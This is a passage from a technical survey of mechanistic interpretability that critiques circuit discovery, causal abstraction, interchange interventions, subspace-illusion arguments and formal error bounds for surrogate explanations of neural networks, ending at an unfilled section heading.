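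Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can perform the same computation. This raises another objection, that the conflicting statements might describe one mechanism in several ways. Mahale checked whether the circuits were right on the same examples. Any two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, almost exactly what their accuracies would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015 overall and below 0.05 at every size. Mahale's circuits were therefore not interchangeable. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because Makou and colleagues varied how common the words were, while Mahale also varied how to find and score the circuits. Mahale's results cover one model and one task.

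### Variation that more data can and cannot remove

Circuits can also change when an analyst uses the same method on new prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces part of this variation to how a leading method, EAP-IG, scores edges. EAP-IG gradually changes the input from an altered prompt to the original. It then multiplies the total change in an edge's signal by the signal's average effect on the output per unit of change. Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of this path, and each unit of increase adds 2 to the output. In the second half, the signal stays at 1, and increasing it further would have no effect. The signal has added 2 to the output, but EAP-IG gives it a score of 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1.

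The paper's alternative, CEAP, multiplies the change within each small step by the effect in that step and adds the results, which gives 2. In tests on four models, its circuits overlapped between samples of 1,000 prompts at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and their faithfulness was comparable.

Rephrasing the prompts causes a different kind of variation. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for making a verb agree with its subject fell into two groups according to the sentence pattern. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. Using more prompts can't remove this difference. A circuit for the whole task has to include the edges for both groups or lose fidelity on one of them, so a tight size limit produces class error.

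The paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in unlimited ways. This goes further than the evidence supports, since several patterns shared a circuit and there may be far fewer distinct circuits than phrasings.

### Statistical tests of a proposed circuit

Researchers can also test specific claims about a circuit instead of scoring it. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* proposes three strict tests.

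- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs, within 10 percentage points.
- **Independence:** when researchers replace the circuit's signals and keep the rest of the model, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the original model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing edges that the researchers have added at random.

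The paper applied them to two circuits that Tracr compiled and four that researchers discovered in trained models. One of the four, the induction circuit, continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
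| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

Removing about half of the edges from the Greater-Than circuit and a fifth from the IOI circuit had little effect on faithfulness, so these circuits were far from minimal.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model, but not by how much. A circuit would therefore pass if it were far too strong on half of the prompts and far too weak on the rest, but fail if it were always slightly worse than the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data gave no clear evidence against the circuit, which is easy to achieve with few prompts. The paper acknowledges that it didn't measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

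A more flexible test compares the circuit with random ones built from complete paths from input to output. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary, even though they failed all three strict tests.

### Combining necessity, sufficiency and specificity

The best defence of circuit research against these criticisms is that it need not depend on one number. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, recommend several causal measures, including these three:

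necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit replaced) / (performance of the full model)

sufficiency = (performance with everything else replaced) / (performance of the full model)

specificity = (effect of intervening on the circuit for the target behaviour) / (sum of its effects on all tested behaviours)

Each measure can reveal a problem that another does not. If a model contains two copies of the same mechanism, either copy alone has a sufficiency of 1 but a necessity of 0. A component that ten behaviours need equally has a necessity of 1 for each but a specificity of only 0.1. The whole model is necessary and sufficient, but not specific to any one behaviour. A small circuit that scores well on all three measures is therefore much harder to dismiss than one with a high faithfulness score, although another circuit might score equally well.

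Khadka combined several such checks on circuits for seven behaviours in GPT-2 small. Replacing the circuit reduced faithfulness from at least 0.82 to between −0.05 and 0.04, and random circuits of the same size scored 0.00. Earlier research had identified components for six of the behaviours, and the circuits contained most or all of those components. Khadka uses "specificity" to mean the comparison with random circuits, so these checks don't show whether the circuits affect other behaviours. Random circuits are also a weak comparison if their edges don't form a complete path from input to output.

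All three tests depend on replacement values, so combining the tests doesn't remove that dependence. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that, under resampling, replacing only the IOI or Greater-Than circuit disrupted the output more than replacing the entire model. One possible reason is that a full replacement reproduces a normal run on another prompt, while a partial one mixes signals from two prompts. The anomaly disappeared when the replacement values were zeros.

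A circuit that passes three tests with different replacements (resampled values, averages and zeros) has stronger support than one that passes three tests with the same replacement. Barez and colleagues treat stability as a separate requirement and suggest measuring sensitivity to the analyst's settings as the highest score minus the lowest, divided by the mean. If a circuit scored 60%, 90% and 120% under the three replacements, its sensitivity would be 0.67, and reporting only the 90% would hide this variation.

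## Whether matching behaviour shows the same mechanism

A perfect fidelity score on every possible input does not establish which steps the model takes. Transformers, for example, can match an automaton without passing through its states. Networks trained on the same task can also reach the same answers by different steps.

### Two ways to add on a clock

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add whole numbers modulo 59. This is like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1, but with 59 hours instead of 12. About a third of the one-layer networks placed the numbers around circles. Most of these then used one of two algorithms, both of which give perfect accuracy.

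- The Clock algorithm adds angles. On an ordinary clock face, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The sum is 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. To do this, the network has to multiply the coordinates of the two points.
- The Pizza algorithm finds the midpoint between the two points. For every pair that adds up to 1, such as 10 and 3 or 6 and 7, the midpoint lies on the line that runs from 12:30 through the centre to 6:30. Each sum has its own line, and the network picks the line nearest the midpoint. This requires absolute values but no multiplication.

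For inputs a and b, each algorithm gives every candidate answer c a score:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)),

where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle. Both scores are highest at the correct answer, so comparing answers can't reveal which algorithm a network uses. The extra factor in the Pizza formula makes the scores smaller when a and b are on nearly opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines meet.

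Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with the scores of a Pizza network, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%. An analyst who knew only the Clock algorithm would therefore have had the wrong mechanism, despite 100% fidelity on the answers and about 75% on the scores.

Looking inside the networks gave clearer evidence. The Pizza algorithm uses only the average of the two points, so nudging either point has the same effect on a score. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of nudging one point depends on where the other is. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the Pizza network measured 0.99 and a Clock network 0.33.

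Whether two networks share a mechanism also depends on how much detail the description includes. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza networks both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders under several divisors. At that level of detail they share a mechanism, even though they combine the two inputs differently.

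### Causal abstraction and interchange interventions

Causal abstraction is a theory of what it means for a network to carry out a simpler algorithm. The algorithm has intermediate variables, and a map links each one to part of the network's internal state. The algorithm abstracts the network if running the network and then translating its state gives the same result as translating first and then running the algorithm. This must hold after interventions on the intermediate values as well as in normal runs.

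A task from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows how researchers test this. The input is two pairs of items, and the output is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, stores the result, and compares it with the result for the right pair. An interchange intervention tests for that stored result in four steps.

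1. Run the network on a source input, such as D D E F, and record the internal value that the map links to "left pair matches". Here the variable is true.
2. Run the network on a base input, such as A B C C, but overwrite that internal value with the recorded one.
3. Make the same substitution in the algorithm. Its output changes from "no" to "yes", because the left result is now true and the right pair matches.
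4. Check whether the network's output is also "yes".

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests in which the two outputs agree. With N possible inputs,

IIA = (1/N²) · Σ [network's output after the swap = algorithm's output after the swap],

where the sum runs over all pairs of base and source inputs. In practice, researchers usually test a random sample of pairs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate, so researchers have to choose them.

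According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an IIA of 100% means that the algorithm exactly abstracts the network, and a lower score indicates how closely it approximates this. But IIA is a fidelity score measured on swaps instead of ordinary inputs, so it has the same limits. If no exact map exists, the best map is the one with the highest average agreement on the tested swaps. An IIA of 85% then means that the algorithm mispredicts 15% of those swaps, not that the network follows the algorithm 85% of the time. The network may use a different algorithm that usually responds in the same way, or the errors may all involve one kind of input. The search may also have missed a better map.

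IIA needs a baseline too. Suppose the left pair matches in half of all inputs, and the map points to an internal value that the network ignores. Overwriting that value never changes the network's output. The algorithm's output doesn't change either in the half of tests where the source and base inputs have the same left result. This useless map therefore has an IIA of 50%, and a score of 85% is only 70% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

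### Causal scrubbing

Interchange interventions check that certain changes have the predicted effect, while causal scrubbing checks that other changes have no effect. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed causal scrubbing at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, they treat an explanation as a claim about which internal values researchers can swap without changing the model's behaviour.

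Suppose researchers hypothesize that a component records only whether the left pair matches. Its value for A B C C should then be interchangeable with its value for any other input whose left pair doesn't match, such as F G H K. To test this, they make random swaps of this kind and measure how much of its performance the model keeps. If later steps also use the component to identify the first item, performance will usually fall.

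A vague hypothesis passes this test easily. A hypothesis that every detail of every component matters permits no swaps, so it passes automatically. A hypothesis about a component that the network ignores also passes, because swapping that component's values changes nothing. Researchers therefore also need to show that changing the variable changes the output, which interchange interventions test. Geiger (2025) describes both methods within the framework of causal abstraction.

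### Thousands of perfect explanations for one small network

These criteria would identify a mechanism if only one explanation could meet them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether this holds in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, which computes whether exactly one of two switches is on.

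The search that started from circuits found 85 that gave the right answer on every test input when the rest of the network was removed. A reading of a circuit treats each unit as a logic gate, such as "both inputs are on", that is consistent with the values the unit takes. The circuits had about 536 such readings each on average, or 45,543 in total.

Starting from algorithms, they tested two candidates and found 159 maps with an IIA of 100%, including at least one for each algorithm. In another network trained on the same task, they tested all 56 formulas for the task up to a certain depth, and four had perfect maps.

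As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when starting from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when starting from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect map, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit.

Some of these explanations conflict less than one might expect from the totals. In one circuit with 24 readings, two differ only in the final unit, which takes its input from two units, P and Q. The final unit outputs "not P" in one reading and "Q and not P" in the other. These differ only when P and Q are both 0, which never happens in a normal run. Setting both to 0 would help decide between the readings, but the criterion for readings involves no interventions. Different maps for one algorithm may also be compatible, because a value can pass through several places on its way to the output, and overwriting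 it at any of them may have the same effect.

The task also gives an algorithm few chances to fail, because two switches have only four settings, which make 16 pairs of base and source inputs. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, though the decline levelled off after four gates. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 perfect circuits. More demanding tasks may therefore reduce the number of explanations without leaving only one.

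Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these experiments. Méloux and colleagues consider the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it helps people predict and control the model. They compare this with the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. This is a good defence of using an explanation for prediction, but it doesn't support a claim that the network uses one particular algorithm.

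### How flexible maps make any algorithm fit

The results also depend on which kinds of map researchers allow. Networks often spread a variable over many neurons, so looking for it in single neurons can fail. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore rotates the network's internal values, swaps some of the rotated values, and rotates back. Training adjusts the rotation to raise the IIA. A rotation is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows non-linear ones.

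Sutter and colleagues prove that without a limit on the map, any algorithm for a task abstracts any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer.
- At every layer, some internal state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.

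The second and third assumptions explain how this is possible. If each internal state identifies its input, a flexible enough map can look up the input and work out the value of any variable. After a swap, the map can select an internal state that leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the map carries out the algorithm regardless of what the network computes.

Sutter and colleagues found that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that cannot do the task. In the task with matching pairs, a non-linear map reached an IIA above 80% on a network with random, untrained weights. They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification, using a proposed algorithm that first determines the order in which the two names appear. With a non-linear map, the algorithm's IIA was 100% on untrained models of every size tested.

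Restricting the maps to linear ones made the results informative again. In the 410-million-parameter model, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy during training and came close to 100% only at the end. In the task with matching pairs, linear maps also showed that the stored results were harder to find in the third layer, a difference that disappeared with non-linear maps.

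This restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions in their internal space. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. A linear search could miss such a variable, so a low score doesn't show that the network lacks it. Linear maps can also perform part of the computation themselves, since the IIA they produced was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy. The set of allowed maps is in effect part of the explanation class, and enlarging it can raise the score without improving the account of the network.

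Testing on unfamiliar inputs is another check. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences, but their IIA was low when the sentences contained names absent from training. The maps had evidently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to read the order of any two names. The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that limited data is enough to learn one that works on new inputs.

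### The dispute over subspace interventions

Even a linear map can be misleading, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied interventions along a single direction v. If h is the internal state for the base input and h′ the state for the source input, the intervention produces

h + ((h′ − h)·v) v,

where v has length 1. This gives the base state the source's value along v and leaves everything else unchanged.

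Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. It turns x into three internal values, (x, 0, x), and outputs 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus the third. The third value carries the signal. The first is disconnected, because it never affects the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, intervening along the direction halfway between the first two values changes the state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, which is exactly what the source input would produce, although the intervention left the third value unchanged. The disconnected value differs between the two inputs, and the intervention used that difference to activate the dormant value. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because it suggests that the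 network sends its signal along a direction that it doesn't normally use.

They found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They used DAS to find directions that carry the order of the two names, then replaced the values along those directions with values from a prompt that reverses the names. A successful swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. They searched in an MLP layer that earlier research had found unimportant, and in the residual stream, the running total to which all layers add their results.

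| Values overwritten | Fall in preference for the right name | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% means that on average the model no longer prefers either name. Removing the disconnected part took away most of the effect in the MLP layer but little of it in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction in the MLP layer is an illusion and the one in the residual stream is genuine.

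In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, the genuine direction is the third value, (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that intervening with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on using the vector at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe the test as an intervention on the direction itself, which means rescaling the vector to length 1, and this gives an output of 5. But the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5 when rescaled, because removing the disconnected parts leaves only one direction. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is better than the genuine direction's result. Either way, the test can't be used to identify the genuine direction in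 this network, so Wu and colleagues are right about the example. Makelov and colleagues also call the example's labels artificial, because rotating the internal values can swap the directions' roles.

The disagreement about GPT-2 is more important. Wu and colleagues regard switching 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. They point out that if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measured preference drops by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues argue that a partial effect matters because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with effects of this size could together switch the answer.

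Makelov and colleagues also report illusions in factual recall, where they looked for a direction that would make a model respond to one factual prompt with the answer to another. Wu and colleagues criticise them for fitting each direction to a single pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one particular answer, and probably wouldn't work for other facts.

The strongest evidence for an illusion in GPT-2 is that overwriting the whole MLP layer with real values from the other prompt didn't move the model towards the wrong name. Changing only one direction in the layer did, so that direction's effect depends on separating it from the changes that normally accompany it. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but think this is unlikely to be common. In either case, the effect of the direction alone doesn't describe what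 the layer normally contributes.

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and see such cases as facts about how networks represent information. This is reasonable if the goal is to find ways of controlling a model, but a dormant pathway does not explain how the model normally does the task. The conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), narrowed the disagreement. Geiger, who had co-written the reply, joined as an author. The paper limits its claim to "naïve approaches" and suggests that the effect is strongest when researchers fit directions to small datasets.

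### One language model standing in for another

The same question arises when researchers study an open language model as a substitute for a closed one. The eleven models that Chlenski and colleagues compared agreed more on the answers than on the effects of deleting sentences. This gap suggests that the models often give the same answer for different reasons, but most of it disappears when the correct answer is held fixed, as these median squared correlations show.

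| Questions | Agreement on answers | Agreement on deletions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is true | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is false | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| True, and both models right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| False, and both models right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The easy distinction between true and false raises the overall agreement on answers but not on deletions, because each deletion compares two versions of the same question. The reversal in the last two rows also needs caution, because when both models are right, their preferences all lie on the same side, and a narrower range tends to lower the correlation.

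The figure for deletions is therefore better evidence on its own than when used to calculate a gap. When Chlenski and colleagues repeated their measurements, the squared correlation between runs was at least 0.91, so measurement noise explains little of the difference between models. Agreement was much lower, at 0.17, when they deleted single words instead of sentences.

Similar internal signals didn't imply similar reasons either. The median squared correlation between the open models' attention patterns (how much weight a model gives to each part of the text) was 0.90. But one model's attention patterns explained almost none of the variation in another model's response to deletions (median 0.002).

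A stand-in model can still be useful if researchers know when to trust it. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B, an open model, to predict which sentence in a prompt influenced GPT-4o most. The prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance, in the third of prompts where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, and 47% of the time in the rest.

### When interventions support a claim about mechanism

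Interventions support a claim about mechanism only under certain assumptions, and researchers can check most of them.

- **The map is simple enough not to do the work itself.** Researchers should choose the kind of map in advance and have some reason to think that the network stores its variables that way. The same search on an untrained network should give a low score.
- **The map works on unfamiliar inputs.** These should include new values of the variables, such as new names, as well as new sentences.
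- **The interventions produce states that the network could normally reach.** Unusual combinations of values can activate dormant pathways, and similar distortions may explain why faithfulness scores sometimes rank circuits in the wrong order.
- **The tests include interventions on which rival algorithms disagree.** If two algorithms predict the same result for every tested swap, even a perfect score can't distinguish them.

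The direction that Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2's residual stream meets several of these conditions. It is linear and lies between the attention heads that earlier research identified as sending the name-order signal and those it identified as receiving it. Most of the direction's effect remained after they removed its disconnected part. Wu and colleagues ran their own search and reached an IIA of about 70% at the same place. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on the same task, linear maps did not score highly on an untrained Pythia model, so it is less likely that a linear search alone creates the effect.

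This is good evidence that GPT-2 carries information about the order of the names at that point and uses it to choose between them. It doesn't establish the rest of the algorithm, such as how the model computes the order. About a quarter of the swaps didn't switch the answer, so either the direction captures only part of the signal or the model also uses other information.

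## Guarantees that bound what the explanation leaves out

A surrogate g can support a firm conclusion about the model f even if it works differently and never matches the model's output exactly. The conclusion depends on how large the residual, f − g, can become.

### Worst-case and average bounds

Suppose a model scores loan applications and approves those that score above zero. Someone has proved that the surrogate's score is within 0.1 of the model's for every application in some region. If g(x) is above 0.1, then

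f(x) ≥ g(x) − 0.1 > 0,

so the model approves the application. In the same way, it rejects every application for which g(x) is below −0.1. The surrogate leaves open only the cases it scores between −0.1 and 0.1, and users can run the model on those. If the decision goes to the highest of several scores, each of which may be off by 0.1, the surrogate's winner has to lead by more than 0.2. Its own score may be 0.1 too high and a rival's 0.1 too low.

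Even a line fitted to x² can support such conclusions. On [0, 1], the line with the smallest worst-case error is x − 1/8, which is off by 1/8 at 0, 1/2 and 1 and by less elsewhere. This is enough to prove that the model's output is above 0.5 whenever x is above 0.75, and below 0.5 whenever x is below 0.5. The output crosses 0.5 at about x = 0.71, which is in the range where the line and its error bound can't determine whether the output is above or below 0.5.

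A bound on the average error supports weaker conclusions. Chebyshev's inequality gives

P(|f(x) − g(x)| ≥ t) ≤ E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / t².

If the mean squared error is 0.0001, errors of 0.1 or more occur on at most 1% of D. If the surrogate's score is also at least 0.1 away from zero on 95% of D, the surrogate and the model must make the same decision on at least 94%. But this bound doesn't show whether a particular application is in that 1%, and the share can grow when the inputs change. A worst-case bound, by contrast, holds for every distribution inside its region.

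Chebyshev's inequality can also be very loose. For the least-squares line x − 1/6, it allows errors of 0.1 or more on up to 56% of the interval, but they actually occur on only 14%, near the two ends.

Random tests are enough to bound the average error if the errors have a known limit. They can't establish a worst-case bound on their own, because there may be a large error on an untested input. A worst-case bound requires either testing every input or an argument from the network's weights.

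### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used explanations to shorten such arguments. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each network had one attention head and no MLP layers, and average accuracy was 99.92%. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The rule "output the largest number" is always correct on this task, so a network's accuracy is also the fidelity of that rule as a surrogate for the network.

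Gross and colleagues aimed to prove a lower limit on the network's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Running the network on every input gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. An explanation makes a shorter proof possible. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to compute the limit from the weights.

Their first shortcut works because the head outputs a weighted average of what it copies from each position. For the input 5, 12, 40, 9, they check inputs such as 5, 5, 40, 9 and 12, 12, 40, 9, which keep the largest and last numbers and contain at most one other number. If the network gets all of these right, it must also get the original right, because a mixture of smaller numbers can't do more harm than the worst of them alone.

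Shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers by relying more on the explanation, such as the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. For whatever the explanation leaves out, they assume the most damaging values possible, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. Ordinary circuit tests use averages, zeros or resampled values instead.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved |
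|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Avoid combinations of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Same, without the averaging step | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The averaging step in the third proof handles sums of two terms that share a variable, y. Suppose one term is 0 or 10 depending on y, and the other is 10 when the first is 0 and 0 when the first is 10, so the sum is always 10. Minimising each term separately gives a lower limit of 0, because each minimum uses a different value of y. Moving the second term's average for each y into the first term gives the correct limit of 10.

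Gross and colleagues propose grading an explanation by the tightness of the bound. Some of their proofs replace the table of attention scores with a single simple pattern. With proof length held constant, these proofs gave tighter bounds for networks whose table was closer to such a pattern. In the clearest case, closeness accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound. However, a loose bound is weak evidence against an explanation, because tightness also depends on the skill of the proof's author. The averaging step, for example, doubled the proved accuracy, but by the paper's own measure it left about as much of the network unexplained as before.

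A short, tight proof is stronger evidence than any score on a sample because it shows that the stated properties of the weights are sufficient for the behaviour on every input. But it doesn't rule out a different explanation with an equally short proof.

### Why small errors compound

Replacing the whole attention table with one pattern causes only a small error. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each of the matrices whose product is the table, each error was small. But the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the resulting accuracy bound was trivial.

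The same thing happens across layers. Andric (2025), in *BlockCert*, proved a general rule in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. If block i of a surrogate differs from block i of the model by at most εᵢ on any input, and block j can magnify a difference by at most a factor Lⱼ, then the final outputs differ by at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · (product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j).

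With 12 blocks and an error of 0.01 in each, the limit on the total error is 0.12 if no block magnifies differences. If every block can double them, the limit is about 41. In practice many errors may cancel, but a proof can use this only if its author shows why they cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation that a person could understand.

Andric also applied the framework to language models with up to 3 billion parameters. The surrogate blocks were copies of the model's own weights, so they were no simpler than the model. The error limits were the largest errors measured on recorded prompts, whereas the theorem requires limits that hold for all inputs. These measurements, which anyone can recompute from the published files, don't bound the residual on other prompts.

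Some of the same researchers have since tried to extend compact proofs to more realistic networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) deals with MLP layers, which the first study left out, in networks that perform modular addition. It treats such a layer as approximating an integral by a sum of rectangles whose widths and heights come from the weights, and aims to bound the layer's behaviour without running it on every input. For 10,000 inputs and a layer with 50,000 weights, this would reduce the work from around 500 million steps to around 60,000.

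Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, see compact proofs as a way to compare explanations from any source, since they favor explanations that are both accurate and simple. They describe a case that needs such a test: two research groups had published incompatible explanations of the same model. A later study of networks for the same kind of task as that model's found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

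Previously, people had to write a new proof for each network. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a general recipe. A crosscoder is a surrogate that reconstructs the values in many layers from one shared list of active features. The recipe bounds the error at each layer by the error at the previous layer, times the layer's magnification, plus any new error.

Part of the new error arises because features interact. For example, a neuron might output its total input if positive and zero otherwise. If one feature contributes 3 and another −2, the neuron's outputs for each alone add up to 3, but its output for both together is 1. The paper trained crosscoders with a penalty on such interactions, mainly on a language model with 33 million parameters. The strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input rose from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss of reconstruction quality.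 Even so, the bounds were informative only for individual MLP layers and were too loose to establish anything for the full model.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call informative bounds for much larger models an open problem. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic estimates of typical error, which would avoid much of the compounding but would no longer bound the error in any particular case.

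### Circuits that provably agree with the model

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove worst-case bounds for circuits, but only over small regions of inputs. Their first guarantee is that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the model's for every input close to any of a few chosen examples. To prove it, they join the full network and a copy restricted to the circuit into one larger network with a shared input. They then bound the difference between the two outputs using a verifier, software that computes guaranteed limits on a network's output over a whole region of inputs. To find the circuit, they start from the full network and remove one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the verifier confirms the bound.

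They compared this with a search that checks the same tolerance only at the examples. The table shows average circuit sizes and how often the ordinary circuits also met the tolerance throughout the region.

| Images | Components in network | Ordinary circuit | Ordinary circuits that held | Proved circuit | Time for proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 72 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
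| Traffic signs | 48 | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Runways | 8 | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

The ordinary search took less than a second. Agreement at the examples was therefore a poor predictor of agreement nearby, and adding a few components fixed this.

The regions are tiny, though. Each digit circuit is proved only for three images and for changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel value. When changes of up to 0.05 were allowed, the proved circuits needed 28.8 of the network's 31 neurons on average, so they explained very little.

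The main guarantee for the image classifiers also covers only the correct class's score, which may differ between the circuit and the model by up to 2 for digits. Another class's score could still overtake it in the circuit but not in the model, so the two may give different answers. Hadad and colleagues also tried a criterion that limits the error in each of the ten digit scores to 4. A circuit's answer is then certain to match the model's if its score leads all others by more than 8, but these circuits needed 28.1 neurons.

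The second guarantee concerns the replacement values for everything outside the circuit. For each example, the circuit's output must stay within δ whatever values the outside components could take on any input in the region. This addresses the worry that a circuit's score depends on the analyst's choice of replacement, at least for values that arise within the region. Circuits found using zeros or averages as replacements met the condition in only 33% to 63% of cases. For everyday objects, the circuits that met it contained 65.6 of 72 filters.

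Even a proof that an explanation agrees exactly with the model on all inputs doesn't identify the model's mechanism. The paper's toy example is a network with two switches, x₁ and x₂, and six components. The network outputs 1 when an odd number of the components output 1. The first component outputs x₂, the second and third output x₁, the fourth and fifth output 1 when exactly one switch is on, and the sixth always outputs 0. The whole network therefore computes x₂.

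The first component alone is a perfect circuit. The second and fourth together are also a perfect circuit, although they don't include the first. Replacing the remaining components with their values from any other single input doesn't distinguish the two circuits either, because those values cancel in both cases. Hadad and colleagues use the example to separate different meanings of "minimal". The first circuit is the smallest possible, while the second is minimal only because removing any part of it breaks the match.

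### Circuits that survive changes to the examples

Anani and colleagues instead certify that the choice of components in a circuit doesn't depend on a few particular examples. Their method works with any procedure for finding circuits.

1. Delete each example with a fixed probability, 60% in the main image experiments.
2. Find a circuit using the remaining examples, and repeat this for 1,000 random deletions.
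3. Include a component if it appears in more than 95% of the circuits, exclude it if it appears in fewer than 5%, and otherwise abstain, which leaves it out of the final circuit.

The guarantee follows from the deletions, because changing one example has no effect in the 60% of runs that delete it. A component's share of the votes can therefore fall by at most 40 percentage points, so one that starts above 95% stays above 55%. With r changes and a deletion probability p, an included component keeps more than half the votes as long as pʳ ≥ 1.5 − 0.95. Protecting against five changes would require deleting about 89% of the examples, which is practical only with a large dataset.

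Anani and colleagues describe the certified circuit as unchanged after such edits. The calculation supports a slightly weaker claim, that each included component keeps a majority of the votes. A component's share could still fall below 95%, in which case a new run would abstain on it.

The method doesn't analyse the network's calculations, so it works for much larger networks than a verifier can handle. Anani and colleagues applied it to standard image classifiers and to GPT-2 small, with 99.9% confidence in the estimated votes. But the certificate doesn't limit the residual. A procedure that ignored the examples and always returned the same ten components would be perfectly stable and could still produce a useless circuit. Anani and colleagues measured their circuits' accuracy separately, by ordinary tests. Their certificate also assumes a fixed search procedure, so it doesn't remove the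 disagreements that Mahale found between analysts who make different choices.

### Keeping the residual in the explanation

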